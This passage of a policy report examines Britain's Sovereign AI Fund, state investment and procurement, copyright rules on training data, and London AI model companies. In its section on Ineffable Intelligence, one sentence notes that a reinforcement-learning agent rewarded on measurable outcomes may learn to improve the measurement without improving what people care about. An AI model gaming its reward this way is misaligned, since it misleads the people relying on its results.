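By the end of November 2026, the fund had bought shares in at least eight companies, including Potential Sciences, which also received compute, and had given compute to six others.

| Type of company | State holds shares | Compute only |
|---|---|---|
| General models, coding, agents and simulation | Ineffable Intelligence | Cosine, Cursive, Odyssey |
| Medicine, biology, chemistry and materials | Isomorphic Labs, CuspAI, Potential Sciences | Prima Mente, Twig Bio |
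| Chips | OLIX, Fractile | none |
| Tools and infrastructure | Callosum, Agon | Doubleword |

The fund first bought shares in Callosum, which writes software that lets different kinds of chip work together. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs as the next two. The fund had added CuspAI and OLIX by early August, and it announced Potential Sciences, Fractile and Agon within three weeks in November.

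Ten of the 14 companies are training their own large models or plan to. This count includes both Ineffable Intelligence's general learning systems and Cosine's coding model. Only four of the ten use the term "foundation model" in the launch material or their own statements: Prima Mente, Twig Bio, Cursive and Agon. Twig Bio's model will help design microbes for manufacturing. Cursive, founded by senior DeepMind alumni, wants to build models for agents that keep learning as people use them. Agon builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI and says it will also train models.

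Most of these models are designed for a single field, as AlphaFold was. Ineffable Intelligence has the clearest general-purpose ambitions, and Cursive may have them too. The fund has therefore backed more companies in science and medicine than companies that could compete with Gemini, which fits its strategy but not Clifford's original hope.

Isomorphic Labs is the fund's strangest choice. Alphabet set it up in 2021 to turn DeepMind's work on proteins into medicines, yet the government justified the fund partly as a way to rely less on "a small number of foreign tech giants". The investment may well help British drug research, but it does little to increase British ownership of AI companies.

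### The British Business Bank

The British Business Bank has more money for later funding rounds. By June 2026, it had invested more than £600 million directly in over 50 growing companies, an average of about £12 million each (Young, 2026, *British Business Bank puts UK scale-ups in 'fifth gear'*). At its target of £400 million a year, it would invest as much as the Sovereign AI Fund's original budget in 15 months, though only part of the Bank's money goes to AI.

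The British Business Bank has invested alongside the Sovereign AI fund in Ineffable Intelligence and Fractile. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol, raised more than £500 million in November at a valuation of over £5 billion. The release does not break down the total, so the state may have supplied only a small part of it.

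The Bank also invests in private venture funds, whose managers choose the companies. In October it invested £180 million in six funds for AI and other research-heavy technology, according to Tech.eu's *British Business Bank invests £180M across AI and deeptech funds* (2026). It has also agreed to invest up to £150 million in a fund run by Playground Global, a Californian venture firm. Business Quarter's *Molten reaches £175m close with state backing* (2026) describes a £75 million commitment to a fund that Molten Ventures, a listed London investor, is raising for later funding rounds. Molten added £100 million of its own and hopes the fund will reach £350 million, but it will invest across Europe as well as in Britain. Investing through funds can add private money to public money and train British fund managers, but it gives the Bank less say over where the money ends up.

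### How far £500 million goes

At the late November exchange rate, £500 million was about $650 million, or 0.8% of the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its flotation. The October Budget increased the fund, but official sources differ on the amount. *Budget 2026* (HM Treasury and Koopman, 2026) gives £60 million, while *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives £140 million. Even the larger increase would bring the fund to only about 1% of what Anthropic raised.

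A single £10 million investment would pay for about one training run of the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, with nothing left for salaries or experiments. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every three hours.

Even if the fund had given all £500 million to one laboratory, that laboratory would have had only about a fifth of what Mistral had raised by September 2025, and Mistral is not at the frontier. The state could still have started a serious model company this way, but the company would have needed private investors for most of its later funding.

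### What a small stake can do

State backing could reassure private investors who have never heard of a company's founder. David Silver hardly needed that help, but it may have mattered more to Potential Sciences, which raised a seed round of at least £10 million. Its founder, Hatem Helal, says its software makes quantum chemistry calculations a hundred times more efficient, a claim few investors could check. Wise also offers the fund's companies introductions to larger investors and a "hotline to the British Business Bank".

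The best evidence on whether government approval helps a company attract investors comes from the United States. The economist Sabrina Howell found in 2017 that an early research grant from the Department of Energy roughly doubled a small company's chance of later raising venture capital. The grants seemed to work because they paid for prototypes, not because winning one impressed investors. If the same is true in Britain, a million GPU hours may help an unknown company more than the government's name on its shareholder list, because the company can use them to show that its idea works.

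The fund may also influence where a company grows. A start-up that trains on a machine in Bristol, hires through the fast visa route and sells to a British ministry has practical reasons to stay. Ravi Solanki, a co-founder of Prima Mente, said the compute helped make Britain the right place for the company's work. He said this in a government press release, so it is weak evidence of what the company would otherwise have done.

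An investment of £10 million does not give the state control. It buys a quarter of a company, roughly a blocking stake, only if the whole company is worth £40 million or less. The same sum buys about 3% of Agon at its November valuation of $450 million, and at most 0.2% of Fractile. Shareholder agreements in start-ups also commonly let a majority force the other shareholders to join a sale. If the state had owned 3% of DeepMind in 2014, it would have received about $20 million from Google and the sale would have gone ahead.

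### The dispute over public stakes

Critics of the fund say its investments are too small and spread too widely. Wise replies that £5 million or £10 million can change an early-stage company's course, and that the Bank and private investors can supply the larger rounds. He is probably right about software tools and specialised scientific models. For a general-purpose model, his argument depends almost entirely on those other investors, and most of those able to invest on the scale required are American.

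Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange in June in which a peer listed seven countries that were investing in national models, including France, South Korea and Canada, and asked whether the fund would do the same. The minister answered that it would build up areas where Britain could realistically gain a comparative advantage. Since the fund was not trying to produce a frontier model, its failure to produce one is not a fair basis for judging it.

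Several of the fund's companies also had no shortage of private money. The seed round in which it backed Ineffable Intelligence was $1.1 billion, and OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in 2026, before the fund invested. When the state buys shares at the price private investors pay, it gets something of equal value, so the purchase is not really a subsidy, although free compute is closer to one. It is harder to tell whether these purchases changed anything, since investors such as Alphabet's growth fund CapitalG and the American firm Lightspeed could surely have covered a few million pounds more of Fractile's round.

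The government's case for buying in anyway is the possible return. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* traces Labour's policy to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that a state that helps companies through their riskiest years should keep shares in them, so that a few great successes pay for the failures. Her argument is strongest when the state invests early. Leaving aside later share issues, £10 million invested at a valuation of £50 million grows tenfold if the company reaches £500 million. The same sum invested in Fractile at a valuation of £5 billion grows tenfold only if the company reaches £50 billion, about twice what SoftBank paid for Arm. That is possible, but Fractile had no trouble finding other backers.

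The state probably matters more to Fractile and OLIX as a customer than as an investor. They and Lumai won the £146.8 million of public chip contracts announced in December, an average of £49 million each, nearly five times the fund's usual maximum.

Another peer complained in the Lords that British companies were passing to foreign investors and platforms once they needed to grow. The minister replied by pointing to public compute, government purchasing and AI Growth Zones. These could make Britain a better place to run a company, but none of them determines who owns the company. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes a company as anchored in Britain if its founders, its leadership, its operating headquarters or a large proportion of its talent are there, a definition that would include Google DeepMind.

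There are also complaints about access. A founder commenting on *24 Months*, an essay by Kendall, then technology secretary, describes trying for two years to interest the government in an AI product and getting a form letter at the end. Wise, by contrast, has described meeting a company's founders on a Monday and deciding to invest by the Wednesday. Neither story is typical, and a fund that moves quickly for people its staff know can still be hard for a stranger to reach.

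Outsiders cannot easily check whether the fund gives value for money, because it keeps the size of each investment secret, as many venture funds do. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) notes that even the state's share of Agon's $70 million round is undisclosed. Narayan has said officials will judge the fund partly by how much private capital it mobilises. That measure will overstate the fund's effect if officials count whole rounds like Fractile's, which private investors would probably have filled without the state.

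Kendall accepts that some investments will fail and has promised to stand by the team when they do. Her main precedent is Inmos, a chip company that James Callaghan's government founded with public money in 1978. She credits Inmos with starting Bristol's semiconductor industry, and its former staff with helping to build Arm. Arm grew out of Acorn, a Cambridge computer maker, so its link to Inmos is loose, but Bristol's chip designers, including Graphcore's founders, owe a good deal to Inmos. The state owned about three-quarters of Inmos, a far larger stake than the Sovereign AI Fund takes in any company. Margaret Thatcher's government sold that stake to the British company Thorn EMI in 1984, and Inmos passed to SGS-Thomson, a French-Italian chipmaker, in 1989.

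## Customers, public contracts and training data

The British government can also support an AI company by buying its products. Founders have reason to prefer customers to investors because customers do not ask for shares. A frontier developer also soon needs more money than investors alone are likely to provide.

### Why revenue matters

Suppose a laboratory's annual costs grow by a factor of g every year. After the first few years, each new bill is about

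g − 1

times everything the laboratory has spent so far. At Anthropic's fourfold growth in compute spending, each year's bill is about three times all the earlier ones combined. A laboratory that started with $100 million and grew at that rate would spend $2.1 billion in its first three years and $6.4 billion in its fourth.

A laboratory with no customers doesn't have to pay to serve them, so its costs might grow more slowly. But even if its costs only doubled each year, it would have to raise as much each year as in all previous years combined. Eventually its investors will refuse, and it will have to stop training larger models or sell itself. Anthropic avoided this by finding paying customers.

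Companies that already sell other software find customers for their AI models more easily. Google can put Gemini into its search engine, Android phones and Gmail, and Microsoft can put Copilot into Word and Outlook. In January 2025 Google added Gemini to its office software for businesses and raised the subscription price by a few dollars. As a result, many customers got the model without choosing it over another. A start-up has to persuade the same customers to sign a new contract, carry out a security review and pay a second bill.

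This advantage is large but not decisive. OpenAI and Anthropic had no search engine, cloud service or office software when they started. ChatGPT attracted users directly. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and programmers, partly through the clouds of Amazon and Google, which had both invested in it. A British developer could also sell through those clouds, as Mistral does, and would not have to depend on customers in Britain.

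### How public bodies buy AI

The public sector is one of Britain's largest technology customers. It spends £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to a summary of *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

The government's dealings with the American laboratories began with memorandums of understanding, signed with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind later that year. These did not commit it to buy anything, but such agreements give companies time with officials who may later write tenders. Google's cloud business also offered to help train up to 100,000 civil servants. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 staff in October 2025, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, starting with help for jobseekers.

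Other AI reaches officials through software they already have. In late 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, which works inside Office programs. McCluggage, a former director of government IT policy, argues in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem* that this dependence on Microsoft matters more than the contracts that make the news.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, made a similar point about cloud services in a March 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). She cited findings by the competition regulator that Amazon had 40% to 50% of the British market and Microsoft 30%. She said that every AI model in use in the public sector was proprietary and that there was no British large language model. The last claim is too strong, since Stability AI has released some large language models, but none was near the frontier by 2026.

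### The June 2026 warning

In its report, published on 3 June, the committee called the state's reliance on a few American suppliers an "unacceptable point of weakness". Its most worrying example was Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by Peter Thiel, who was also an early backer of DeepMind. Palantir runs the NHS Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data, under a seven-year contract from 2023 worth up to £330 million. The Ministry of Defence also awarded it a £240 million contract without a competitive tender. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, puts the total for Palantir's deals with the British government at £992 million.

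Palantir's software connects a customer's data to models that other companies make, so Palantir does not compete with model developers. Onwurah told MPs there were reports that its defence work serves mainly to bring in Anthropic's models. A British laboratory could therefore lose a public customer without having the chance to bid, because Palantir had already picked the model.

The MPs wanted ministers to publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026 and to use a break clause in the NHS contract in February 2027. They also proposed that public bodies spend a minimum share of their technology budgets on British-owned start-ups and smaller companies, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Such recommendations do not bind the government, as Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*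 notes.

Ministers have rejected the first recommendation. In November the health minister, James Frith, told MPs that Palantir would keep the NHS contract until 2029, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. The search for a successor will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith wants open standards and more room for British technology. Foreign companies can still bid, but he did not say whether Palantir would be one of them.

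### Why a new supplier struggles

A public body that wants to buy a large system normally publishes its requirements, checks that bidders are financially sound and experienced, and scores their offers. A start-up with little turnover and no similar past contracts can fail the checks on finances and experience, however good its product is. Large companies also have full-time bid writers.

Trade law limits how far officials can favour a British bidder. Britain and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, which generally requires public bodies in each country to treat the other's suppliers the same as domestic ones in contracts above a certain value. The agreement exempts national security and much research and development. Ministers who wanted to reserve a large, ordinary software contract for a British company would need to fit it into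 one of these exemptions.

Once a supplier is in place, it is hard to replace. An NHS trust that changes its data platform has to move its records, rebuild the connections to other systems, retrain staff and run both platforms for a while. Other companies may therefore decide not to bid. Computer Weekly reports that Amazon's cloud business was the only bidder for a ten-year, £472 million contract with the tax authority in March 2026.

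A rich company can accept an initial loss to get into this position. Palantir first worked for the NHS during the Covid-19 pandemic for £1, according to *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* (Onwurah, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar offer to American federal agencies in August 2025, at $1 for the first year. A British start-up with 18 months of cash cannot afford to serve a large department at a loss.

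Reserving part of the budget would help some British companies. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026) quotes a proposal to set aside a growing percentage of non-defence AI spending for them. Reserving 5% of the state's whole £26 billion digital budget would provide £1.3 billion a year, slightly more than Mistral raised in an average year up to September 2025. But most of the digital budget pays for staff, networks and ordinary software, and model developers would get only a small part of it.

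### The £100 million competition

On 31 August 2026 the government opened the first contests in a £100 million scheme under which departments pay British AI companies to develop and test products. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes four challenges:

- software that automates NHS paperwork, coordinates care and supports decisions
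- ways to run AI on fewer or cheaper chips
- secure links between defence data and frontier AI
- tests of the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision

The scheme deals with several obstacles that small companies face. Officials can pay part in advance, so a company does not need large reserves, and companies that win contracts keep the intellectual property. Because the contracts are for research and development, the government can probably reserve them for British companies without breaking its trade commitments.

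None of the four challenges requires a new foundation model. A company could meet the NHS challenge with software built on Claude or Gemini, and would then pay part of the public money to an American developer in usage fees. For the defence challenge, a British company would almost have to build on a foreign model, because every leading frontier model it could connect to military data is foreign.

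The sums are also too small to sustain a model developer. The whole £100 million would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about 29 hours. The scheme pays only for a demonstration, and the announcement does not commit any department to buying the finished product. A successful company may then have to compete in an ordinary tender against the suppliers the scheme had protected it from.

American public contracts are larger. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so a single one could exceed the whole British scheme. But Anthropic earned almost $200 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The US government had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, as Onwurah mentioned in the debate, and its revenue still grew. The American frontier companies grew by selling to private customers, so British procurement does little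 to explain why London has none. Procurement matters more to companies that sell specialised products to hospitals, the armed forces or councils, because the state may be their main customer.

### What copyright law allows

A model developer also needs training data. Most of the useful text, pictures and music belongs to somebody, and collecting it involves making copies, which copyright restricts.

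In Britain, someone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computer analysis only if the purpose is non-commercial research. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) lists this exception as text and data mining. A company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model needs a licence, as Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) confirms. A university team can use the exception for its research but cannot simply hand the copies to a spin-out company.

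The European Union also lets companies mine works unless the owner has reserved the right, for example through an instruction readable by web crawlers. Research organisations do not have to obey such reservations. American law has no special rule for training. A developer sued by an author can argue "fair use", and the court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the developer took and the effect on the market for the original.

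| Place of training | Commercial training on protected works | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Needs a licence | A claim for any unlicensed copying |
| European Union | Allowed unless the owner has opted out | Disputes over which opt-outs count |
| United States | Allowed if it is fair use | A court may reject the defence years later |

Training in America still carries legal risk, despite fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, more than Ineffable Intelligence raised in its seed round. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* (Guo, 2026) reports that copyright owners filed further AI lawsuits that month.

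### Getty Images v Stability AI

The main British case shows that a legal claim over training data can depend on where the copying happens. Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued the London company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

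Getty continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which applies to people who import or distribute infringing copies that someone else made. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty argued that if making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright, bringing the finished model into Britain should count as importing an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, holding that a model that does not store or reproduce the photographs is not a copy of them.

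The court did not decide whether training on protected works is lawful, because Getty had abandoned those claims. In a later ruling on permission to appeal, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge insisted that the order record this so that nobody could suggest otherwise. Getty was about to take the secondary claim to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

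If Getty wins, a company that trains a model abroad might infringe copyright by bringing its parameters into Britain. That could affect American companies as well as British ones, but perhaps not equally. A model that stays on servers in Texas and answers questions from London arguably never enters Britain. An open-weight model plainly does when people there download it, and so would a copy in a British data centre, which the country would need if a foreign supplier withdrew.

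### Reform and the creators' case

In December 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception similar to the EU's that would let owners opt out. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation opposed it, though many followed template letters, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion. Some AI developers also disliked the proposal because they thought it stricter than the rules in competing countries. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) dropped the proposal as the preferred option without replacing it.

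Ministers had made little more progress by the autumn. In August they responded to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a legal duty to disclose training material, by saying they would not change the law until they were confident the changes would work. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject after the break-up of DSIT (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

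Creators have good reasons to oppose a wider exception. A developer can train a model on an illustrator's pictures without paying, and the model can then produce cheap substitutes for them. An opt-out gives creators limited protection, because other people repost their work on sites they do not control, and a developer cannot easily remove a work from a trained model. Unless companies disclose what they train on, creators may never find out that their work was used. Some developers already pay for licences, and they would have less reason to do so if the law made the same material free. Elton John and Paul McCartney are the famous objectors, but Dinenage says in ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) that the concerns extend far beyond the stars.

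The best argument against restricting training data is that countries that restrict it may lose the chance to build models that understand their own language and culture. Biga (2026) makes this argument in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, and adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces. An adviser to the EU's highest court took the same view of outputs in November, suggesting that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers reproduce news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The language argument is weak for Britain because American developers already train on enormous amounts of English, though it is stronger for Welsh and Gaelic.

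Biga is right that one side's gain from this choice is largely the other's loss. In Britain, much of the gain could also go abroad, because a copyright exception would apply equally to Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute to take advantage of it than a London start-up.

### How much the copyright rule explains

The rule is mostly an inconvenience for a well-funded company, which can rent chips in the United States, collect and copy the data there, and bring the finished model back to Britain. The High Court's decision allows this for now. Cheaper electricity is also a reason to train in the United States. The company still needs American legal advice and, if it sells in the EU, a policy for respecting European opt-outs, but these costs are small compared with the cost of computing for a frontier model.

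Europe's experience also suggests that a wider copyright exception is not enough. EU countries had to introduce their exceptions by June 2021, yet France produced one notable model in 2025, the same number as Britain. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* says the present law's effect on the economy is uncertain, but accepts that it may limit growth. Copyright law has more influence on where companies put their machines. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its complaint about regulation concerned a data centre rather than a British model company.

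Copyright matters most to start-ups that depend on free public compute. Isambard-AI is in Bristol, so a company that copies articles and books onto it for commercial training is copying them in Britain and needs licences that it probably cannot afford. The company can avoid this by using scientific data, as Prima Mente does, or by adapting an open-weight model with material it has permission to use, but neither approach produces a new general-purpose language model. The government could help these companies without a wider copyright exception by paying for licensed collections and offering them alongside the GPU hours. It is already looking at a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for such material, but in the March report it promised only to assess what the exchange could do.

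## London's model companies, and why Mistral arose in Paris

Several London companies train their own large models, and two of them raised more than $1 billion each in 2026, but none yet sells a general-purpose model near the frontier. Cosine, the one attempting a very large language model, has raised in total about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in four hours.

| Company | What it trains | Main source of chips | Funding |
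|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Images, video and sound | Rented, mostly from Amazon | $101 million round in 2022 |
| Wayve | Driving models | Rented from Microsoft | $1.2 billion round in 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Systems that learn by trial and error | Rented from Google | $1.1 billion round in 2026 |
| Cosine | Language models for code and regulated industries | Isambard-AI | About $15 million in total |
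| Emulate | Simulated worlds | Not disclosed | In talks for up to $700 million in September 2026 |

### Stability AI

London had a world-famous model three months before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2022 Stability AI, founded by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, released Stable Diffusion, an image model that people could download and run on a good home computer. Researchers at a university in Munich and at Runway, an American video company, had done much of the scientific work, while Stability AI mainly supplied the chips. Training took about 150,000 GPU hours on 256 Nvidia A100s and would have cost about $600,000 at market prices.

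Two American firms, Coatue and Lightspeed, led a $101 million investment in Stability AI two months later. The company spread the money across language, music, video and biology while renting thousands of chips. Forbes later reported that Stability AI had planned to spend $99 million on compute in 2023, against expected revenue of $11 million. Stable Diffusion had millions of users, but they could run it without paying the company.

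Mostaque resigned in March 2024. Several researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left by then, and they went on to found Black Forest Labs in Germany. New investors rescued Stability AI that summer and turned it towards tools for film, advertising and music. The largest language model it trained from scratch had 12 billion parameters, so the company was never close to the frontier in language.

### Wayve

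Wayve, founded in Cambridge in 2017 and now based in London, has done much better by staying in one field. Most self-driving companies used to combine detailed maps with many hand-written rules. Wayve trains a single neural network to turn camera images into steering, braking and acceleration, and hopes the network will work in cities that weren't in its training data.

Wayve also trains world models, which generate realistic video of what might happen next on a road, so that engineers can test the driving model on rare dangers. Its first, GAIA-1, had about 9 billion parameters in 2023. The largest part of GAIA-1 trained for 15 days on 64 A100s, or about 23,000 GPU hours, which is slightly more than a small company can now get free through Rapid Access.

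Most of Wayve's money has come from abroad. The Californian firm Eclipse backed it early, and SoftBank led a $1.05 billion round in 2024 that included Nvidia and Microsoft. Its customers include Nissan, which plans to sell cars with Wayve's software from 2027. Wayve is probably the most successful British model company so far, but its driving models can't do general work such as drafting contracts or fixing programs.

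### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company is the only one in London that aims to build general-purpose AI and has a great deal of money. The American firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led its seed round in April 2026. *British Business Bank backs UK AI firm with USD $20m* (Bacudo, 2026) lists Nvidia, Google, Index, EQT and DST Global among the other investors. Nvidia's venture arm reportedly invested at least $250 million (Quartz, 2026). The British Business Bank invested $20 million, less than 2% of the round.

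The company was valued at $5.1 billion after the investment, according to its lawyers (Cooley, *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). The new investors' $1.1 billion therefore bought about 22%. Silver, his staff and his earliest backers kept the other 78%, so the company is probably still under British control, unless the new investors obtained unusual voting rights. Two more rounds that each sold 22% of the company would reduce the 78% stake to about 48%.

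Silver wants to build what he calls a superlearner, a system that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience. A language model starts by predicting text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, a program usually called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It tries to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

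where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. AlphaZero, one of Silver's programs at DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go this way, by playing against itself with nothing but the rules.

Investors at Sequoia summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." (Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). The best argument for it comes from Go, where AlphaGo Zero, which never studied a human game, won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. An agent that learns from people may pick up their limits along with their knowledge, and it eventually runs out of human data.

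But a game of Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a computer can play millions of games and score each one perfectly. Most of science and ordinary life has neither. In April 2025 Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". The Decoder describes it as centred on world models, simulations in which agents can predict the results of their actions. They suggest taking rewards from measurable outcomes such as health or exam results. An agent may then learn to improve the measurement without improving what people care about, and it will learn mistakes from a simulation that is wrong about the world.

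Several of Silver's own systems also relied on human data, which his plan would avoid. The original AlphaGo started from human games, AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, started from recordings of human matches, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, started from a pre-trained language model. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it only played games. Rediscovering language and science without them would be a much larger achievement.

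Ineffable Intelligence needs a lot of compute for this, because its agents must generate their experience as well as learn from it. In June Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would supply one of its largest clusters of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls Google the exclusive partner, but Google itself says "preferred", which leaves Silver free to use other suppliers. The companies did not disclose the number of chips, their location or the price.

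Google now owns shares in Ineffable Intelligence, rents it chips and competes with it through DeepMind. Google has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, so this is not unusual. Still, the London company with the best chance of becoming a British frontier developer depends on a competitor for chips, its most important input.

The Next Web's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) notes that the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap when the deal was announced. Six people had joined as cofounders by September, four of them from DeepMind, including Junhyuk Oh, who led the reinforcement learning on AlphaStar. Kahn reports that Lasse Espeholt will run compute and engineering. A British founder with $1.1 billion can evidently recruit experienced people in London, despite the salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI. But nobody outside the company can yet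 judge how close its systems are to the frontier.

### Cosine and Lumen Sovereign

Cosine is trying to build something much closer to an ordinary frontier model, with a tiny fraction of the money. The company has about 30 employees, according to a press headline on its *Newsroom* page. It makes coding models that banks, defence contractors and public bodies can run on their own machines, including air-gapped ones, which are not connected to outside networks. Alistair Pullen, its chief executive, says American coding tools are "legally off the table" for many of its customers (Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026)).

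In June 2026 Cosine announced Lumen Sovereign, a model that it will train using time on Isambard-AI provided by the Sovereign AI programme. BAE Systems, BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and others signed memoranda of understanding to help define its uses and security requirements. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* describes these as "memoranda, not contracts", so nobody has promised to buy the model. The memoranda are still useful to Cosine, because a small company can rarely get a dozen large institutions to explain what they would need before buying.

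Cosine is probably not training the model from scratch. Tech.eu reported in June that the model would be built with Cosine's own data at every stage "rather than being adapted from an existing open-source checkpoint" (a saved set of trained parameters). But Cosine's technical plan in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) is to take "a known-good Mixture-of-Experts architecture" and enlarge it, a process called upcycling. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Upcycling normally means copying the experts in a trained model to make a bigger one, then continuing the training so that the copies learn different things.

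The plan also includes "instruction recovery", which restores a model's ability to follow instructions after further training has weakened it. A model trained from scratch would have no such ability to recover. Cosine may be starting from a smaller model that it trained itself, which would reconcile the two accounts. But the coding model it released in April, described in Cosine's *Lumen Outpost* (2026), is a fine-tuned version of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Cosine also built its 2024 model, Genie, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company's good benchmark results show skill in the later stages of training more than in the first.

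The compute budget supports the same conclusion. Cosine plans to use 500,000 GPU hours, worth about $1.5 million at $3 an hour. Isambard-AI, running in full, would provide that many in less than four days. At the speed assumed earlier, those hours amount to about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of what DeepSeek used for the main stage of training V3. Lumen Sovereign will have a trillion parameters and use 49.2 billion of them for each token, so the budget would be enough to train it on at most about 2.4 trillion tokens.

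*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports that Soofi S, a much smaller German and English model, was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. This was feasible because Soofi S uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Cosine's budget is reasonable for extending a good existing model but very small for creating a trillion-parameter one.

Cosine had not released Lumen Sovereign by early December 2026. It had aimed to finish the model by the end of the year, but in *The Sovereign Frontier Model* it still called the model "planned" and scheduled early access for coalition members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. A delay of a few months is normal for such a project. In *Sovereign AI you control*, Cosine also promises a version with 200 billion parameters. It has not published benchmark scores for the model, so its claim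 to "frontier" capability is based only on its plans.

The model could still be valuable to a bank that cannot send its data abroad. But it would depend on foreign technology, since Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and it would compete with every open-weight model the bank could install itself.

### Smaller laboratories

Three members of DeepMind's world-model team founded Emulate in August 2026. If its seed round closed as planned, it is the best funded of the newer companies. One founder, Jack Parker-Holder, was a principal researcher on Genie 3, which turns a written description into a three-dimensional world that a user can explore. The Financial Times put Emulate's valuation before the new investment at $3.7 billion, and Bloomberg put it at $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). The terms were not yet final.

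Thore Graepel, another veteran of AlphaGo, launched Metis Reasoning in October with a team of 12. The company argues in its white paper that "no amount of scaling" will make language models reason reliably. According to *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026), it wants to build a system that keeps an explicit record of its knowledge and its degree of certainty, and accepts a new claim only when a separate judgment system finds enough evidence. This would make errors easier to trace, but the company has not yet shown that the approach works on as wide a range of tasks as language models do.

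Two other companies, General Reasoning and Locai Labs, do work on language models. General Reasoning applies reinforcement learning to language-model agents. Ross Taylor, who runs it, argues that DeepMind crowded out a British competitor, which is also a complaint about his own company's position. Locai Labs made its L1-Large model by further training Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

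### Why former DeepMind staff avoid language models

Silver, Graepel and Emulate's founders could all have tried to build a rival to Gemini, but none did. They may think the incumbents are too far ahead. Silver's entire seed round would pay for about ten days of Anthropic's compute, and investors can make the same calculation. Dina describes world models as a less crowded field than language models.

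Conviction is also a good explanation, at least for Silver. Fortune (2026) describes him as often considered one of reinforcement learning's "most dogmatic proponents", and he held his views on it long before he needed to raise money. Founders' explanations deserve some caution, because saying that the obvious project is too expensive would not attract investors. But Silver, Graepel and Parker-Holder are also continuing the work they did at DeepMind, whose London laboratory made its name in games and simulated worlds. People who had specialised in language models could expect large offers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

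A shortage of money explains Cosine's position much better than Silver's. Cosine chose language models and has to economise at every stage, while Silver had $1.1 billion and still chose a different method.

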